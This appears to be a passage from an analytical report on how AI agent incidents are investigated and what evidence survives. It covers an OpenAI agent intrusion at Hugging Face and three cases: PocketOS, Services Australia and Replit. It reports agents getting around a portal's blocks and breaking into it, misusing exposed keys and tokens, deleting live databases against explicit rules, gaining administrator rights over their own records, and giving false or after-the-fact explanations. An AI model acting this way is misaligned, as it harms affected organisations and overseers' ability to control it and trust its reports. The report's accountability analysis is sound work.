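A fuller test would compare each of the 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's records with the transcript of the agent that took it. This would be difficult because the transcripts give approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points in the transcripts where an agent was shown the time, such as in a web server's reply. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions so the investigators could check this method.

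Outside records have their own weaknesses. They cover only what reaches the outside organisation's systems, so Hugging Face's logs would probably not have shown the small tests, which the agents ran in their own environment. The agents also had full control of the Modal customer's sandbox and could have altered the logs there that Hugging Face relied on. They could not reach HiddenLayer's copies, but those cover only a small part of the attack. Outside parties also may not be neutral, since Hugging Face had to explain a failure of its own security and HiddenLayer sells protection against attacks like this one.

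Still, keeping every record of the intrusion at OpenAI looks worse than splitting them. The company that might be at fault would have held all the records, and the agents under investigation could have reached some of them. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored their message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages but cannot exclude it.

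Because the two investigations were separate, for about a week Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it and OpenAI did not know that it had to act. Most of that delay came before the companies shared what they had found. They made the connection the same day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

### The terms of access

Hugging Face's logs give outsiders some check on what happened there, but they don't cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI holds nearly all the records of that attack, and it excluded the attack from the inquiry. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, objected to the exclusion in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He argued that the attack on OpenAI probably mattered more than the one on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether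 the company was fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the newspaper that AI companies could give outside experts access to their systems, since such experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations.

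The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's earlier proposal for investigations in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators could do neither at OpenAI. The company had deactivated the main model and said that its own researchers could not use it either, and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. OpenAI does discuss those origins in its own report, where it says that cheating and unauthorised probing of systems increased during training. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

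The investigators had six days. Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during that time, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free API credit from OpenAI. OpenAI's safeguards hindered the work at first, as other providers' safeguards had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the investigators access without those restrictions.

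GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes a careful person would have avoided and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face's analysis also depended on a language model, but that model came from an unrelated company.

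They also acknowledge in their report that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Any voluntary arrangement has this problem, because the company can decline to repeat it.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases, and that the terms fall short of the employee-like access its chief executive promised in September. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes its choice of assessors and its voluntary agreement to the assessments.

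Apollo's terms are in some respects more generous than the August inquiry's. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. All these terms concern OpenAI's own records, so an assessor who wanted to check a transcript against Hugging Face's logs would probably need a separate agreement with Hugging Face.

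## Three other cases: PocketOS, Services Australia and Replit

Outside investigators rarely get to read the transcripts of an agent failure. The public usually has only what the companies involved choose to publish. When a fact is missing from those accounts, a company may be keeping the record private, or the record may have been deleted or never made.

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Services Australia, June 2026 | Replit, July 2025 |
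|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies, mainly Anthropic |
| System provider | Cursor | OpenAI | Replit |
| Deployer | PocketOS | OpenAI | Jason Lemkin, a Replit customer |
| What the agent acted through | Railway's API | The portal's public web interface | Replit's own platform |
| Affected system | PocketOS's database, hosted by Railway | A statistics portal run by Services Australia | Lemkin's database, hosted by Replit |
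| Main open question | Why did the agent choose to delete the data? | What do the agency's own logs show? | Why did the agent act during a freeze on changes? |

### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database and its recent backups.

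Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published the main account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X (as lifeof_jer) the next day. He reproduced the command the agent had sent to Railway and said the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the access token used in the command for routine work on its web domains, and had not realised that the token could also delete live data. Crane blamed failures at "two heavily-marketed vendors".

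Railway's account supports part of his complaint. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway's technical blog, which explains that a deletion through the API took effect at once and could not be undone. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The missing delay explains why a single call was enough, and an investigator could not have learned about it from the agent's transcript.

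The two accounts differ on how much data was lost. Crane wrote that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe*. Crane may have accurately described what he could see, since a customer doesn't normally have access to a host's disaster backups. But anyone who relied on his first post would have recorded a temporary loss as permanent.

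The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds* reports that rental businesses reconstructed their reservations during it from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. It helped that the records were split among several companies, because the agent's token gave it no access to Stripe or to anyone's mailbox. Payment receipts could show that customers had made bookings, but they could not help explain why the bookings had vanished.

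Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have published its own account. Cursor's software would normally have kept a trace of the agent's steps between the credential mismatch and the deletion. The trace should show where the agent found the token and whether it looked up what the volume contained. Crane has at least the part of the trace that appeared on his screen. These records probably exist but have not been published.

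The inference record, by contrast, would have expired by about 24 May under Anthropic's default terms for this model. Unless somebody saved a copy, a court that asked for it today would probably get nothing. Railway's log of the call may still exist, but it would probably show a valid token, a volume number and a time, which would add little to the command Crane published.

### Why the agent's "confession" is not a record

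Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, broken explicit rules against taking destructive actions without approval, and failed to check whether the volume was shared between the test and live environments. Crane called this reply a written confession, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reprinted it verbatim.

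The confession is new model output. When Crane typed his question, the scaffold would have sent the model the conversation so far, or a shortened version of it, followed by his question. The model generated its answer from that text and had no separate memory of how it had arrived at the deletion command. If Cursor also returned the encrypted copy of the model's earlier reasoning, the model may have had more to draw on, but Crane could not have read that copy to check the confession.

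An investigator can test some of the confession against other records:

- **The agent broke a rule.** She can compare the agent's instructions with the command it sent.
- **It did not check the volume.** She can search the agent trace for a request that would have done so.
- **It guessed.** This is a claim about how the model reached its decision. The original reasoning trace is the closest evidence, and even that may leave out the real cause.

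For the first two claims, she could find everything in the confession in the instructions and the trace. For the third, the confession is weaker evidence than a reasoning trace, because the model wrote it after the event and in reply to an angry customer. The question probably shaped the answer too, since an agent asked why it ignored its rules will tend to write about rules, even if the more useful explanation is that a token for managing web domains could delete a database.

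The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they come from the chatbot. Investigators could test the chatbot's confession by giving the same transcript and question to a different model that wasn't involved in the deletion. If that model also confessed convincingly, there would be little reason to think that the original answer drew on any special knowledge. Nobody seems to have published such a test for PocketOS. Until someone does, the confession is best used as a list of things to look for in the real logs.

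### Services Australia: 84 days without notice

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI was the model provider, system provider and deployer, as it was in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Services Australia was the outside party.

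The agent got in on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
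| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

The usual figure of 84 days is the time from 18 June, the date in the United States, to 10 September. The two organisations held their first technical conversation on 22 September, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026).

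OpenAI found the breach in its own records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it had begun searching old training and evaluation runs for other organisations its agents had affected. As far as the public record shows, Services Australia had not noticed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

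The contents of the portal's own logs are still not public. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around, and Services Australia reported that the agent had written files to an internal server. Either fact could have come from the agency's logs or from OpenAI, whose email had already mentioned a small test file. The agency's work on 14 and 15 September does not settle where those facts came from, because its staff were confirming that the vulnerability existed, which they could do by testing the portal that week. They would have needed logs from June to confirm that an agent had used the vulnerability then.

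Those logs may exist and be part of the forensic investigation. They may also have expired, or the portal, which officials described as an old system, may never have recorded enough detail. If the portal kept its web logs for 60 days, for example, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 18 August, six days after OpenAI had documented the breach and more than three weeks before it sent the email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is understandable, but the delay put the portal's half of the evidence at risk. OpenAI now says it will notify organisations even when its information is incomplete.

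### OpenAI's changing account

OpenAI had the agent's transcripts throughout, yet its description of the breach changed. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But in its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". Somebody may have read the transcripts more closely in the meantime, or OpenAI may have used "credentials" in a narrower sense in the email. The difference mattered to Services Australia because an organisation needs to replace its credentials once it learns that an intruder has them. OpenAI has consistently said that it found no evidence of access to patient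 records.

The government's early description of the other affected websites also needed correcting. On 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contact with three of them as "entirely normal" and limited to public information (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration data and survey statistics. OpenAI's transcripts could show what the agents took, but OpenAI said it could not tell how much of this was meant to be accessible, because that depended on the Victorian agency's policies.

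TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports a further case that OpenAI added later, in which a model researching wildfires used crafted queries to work out hidden details of a New South Wales parks database. The article also quotes the September email, in which OpenAI offered to provide "supporting evidence as available". OpenAI may have shared some evidence privately, but it does not seem to have published the transcripts.

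Transluce, one of the outside groups that later agreed to assess OpenAI, independently found some of the activity. According to Diario TI's summary of the investigation, agents probed three websites for weaknesses in May and June, and Transluce saw no successful break-ins. It linked the probing of two sites, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to a group of agents attributed to OpenAI, but could not do so for the third, a digital library at the University of New Mexico. OpenAI's statement also describes failed attempts to get past access controls at the Australian institute, so the two accounts broadly agree on that site.

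OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, to review around 50 petabytes of data. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the review goes back to November 2025. OpenAI could go back that far only because it had kept the records of its internal runs. If one of its API customers had run the same agent on 18 June, the default logs would have expired around 18 July, and a review in August would probably have found nothing.

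Monitoring while an agent runs avoids much of this problem. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model in training interacts with the internet in a way it should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. With notice that early, even a website operator who keeps logs for only a week could compare them with OpenAI's.

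### Replit: one company for the agent and the database

Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the applications and databases that customers build with it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

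Replit held far more of the evidence than any single company did in the PocketOS case. It could look up the customer's instructions, the agent's steps and the database log without asking anyone. But the model came from an outside provider, so Replit would have depended on its own copies of the model's inputs and outputs.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained part of the failure on X. He wrote that an agent doing development work had been able to delete live data, which he called unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The equivalent explanation for PocketOS had to come from two companies, with Crane describing the token and Railway describing the missing delay.

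But nobody has publicly established why the agent ran the command during the freeze. Lemkin posted the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had panicked. This explanation has the same weakness as the PocketOS confession, and such answers can be unreliable. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier version, but he tried it and it worked. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would explain why it gave a confident but wrong answer.

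Masad also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. Replit does not seem to have published one, so outsiders can't tell whether the company could determine this from its logs. Solozobov based his low score for the Replit case on public reports, so the score measures what became public and could greatly understate what Replit knew.

Having one company hold the records probably made the failure easier for Replit to investigate and clearly made it easier to fix, but it helped the customer, Lemkin, less. He had only his own chat and whatever Replit chose to show him, with no separate database company whose log he could compare with Replit's. Crane had a second source in Railway, which had its own reasons to explain what its API had done and to correct him about the backups.

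### What case reports can show

Services Australia did not notice an intrusion that affected it for 12 weeks, while another company held a detailed transcript of it. This one case shows that victims will not always find such events in their own logs.

The published cases are a poor guide to how often this happens because of how they became public. PocketOS became known because its founder wrote a dramatic post with a confession in the title. A company whose agent deletes a test database, and whose engineers find the cause in the logs within an hour, has little reason to tell anyone. This makes failures with missing evidence look more common than they are. Failures that nobody notices, like the forty rejections, never become case reports, which has the opposite effect. Both effects carry over to collections of public cases, such as Manifold's ledger, and it is hard to say which is larger.

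Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with something to defend. Crane's company had created the token and stored it where an agent could find it, so he had a reason to emphasise the vendors' failures. Railway sells hosting, and OpenAI was speaking to a government that was considering new regulation. Statements that hurt the speaker, such as Railway's admission about its API or OpenAI's about the credentials, deserve more trust. The number of articles about a case means little, because much of the PocketOS coverage, for example, repeats Crane's post and Railway's reply.

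OpenAI's review could give a better estimate of how often affected organisations notice incidents in their own logs and still have those logs later. The company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations are not publicly known. It could publish how many had already noticed the activity in their logs, and how many still had the logs when its message arrived. These figures would cover only OpenAI's internal agents and the incidents its search could find, but they would not depend on which victims chose to post about what happened. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. A reporting form with fields for who noticed the incident, and from which log, would collect the same information across companies.
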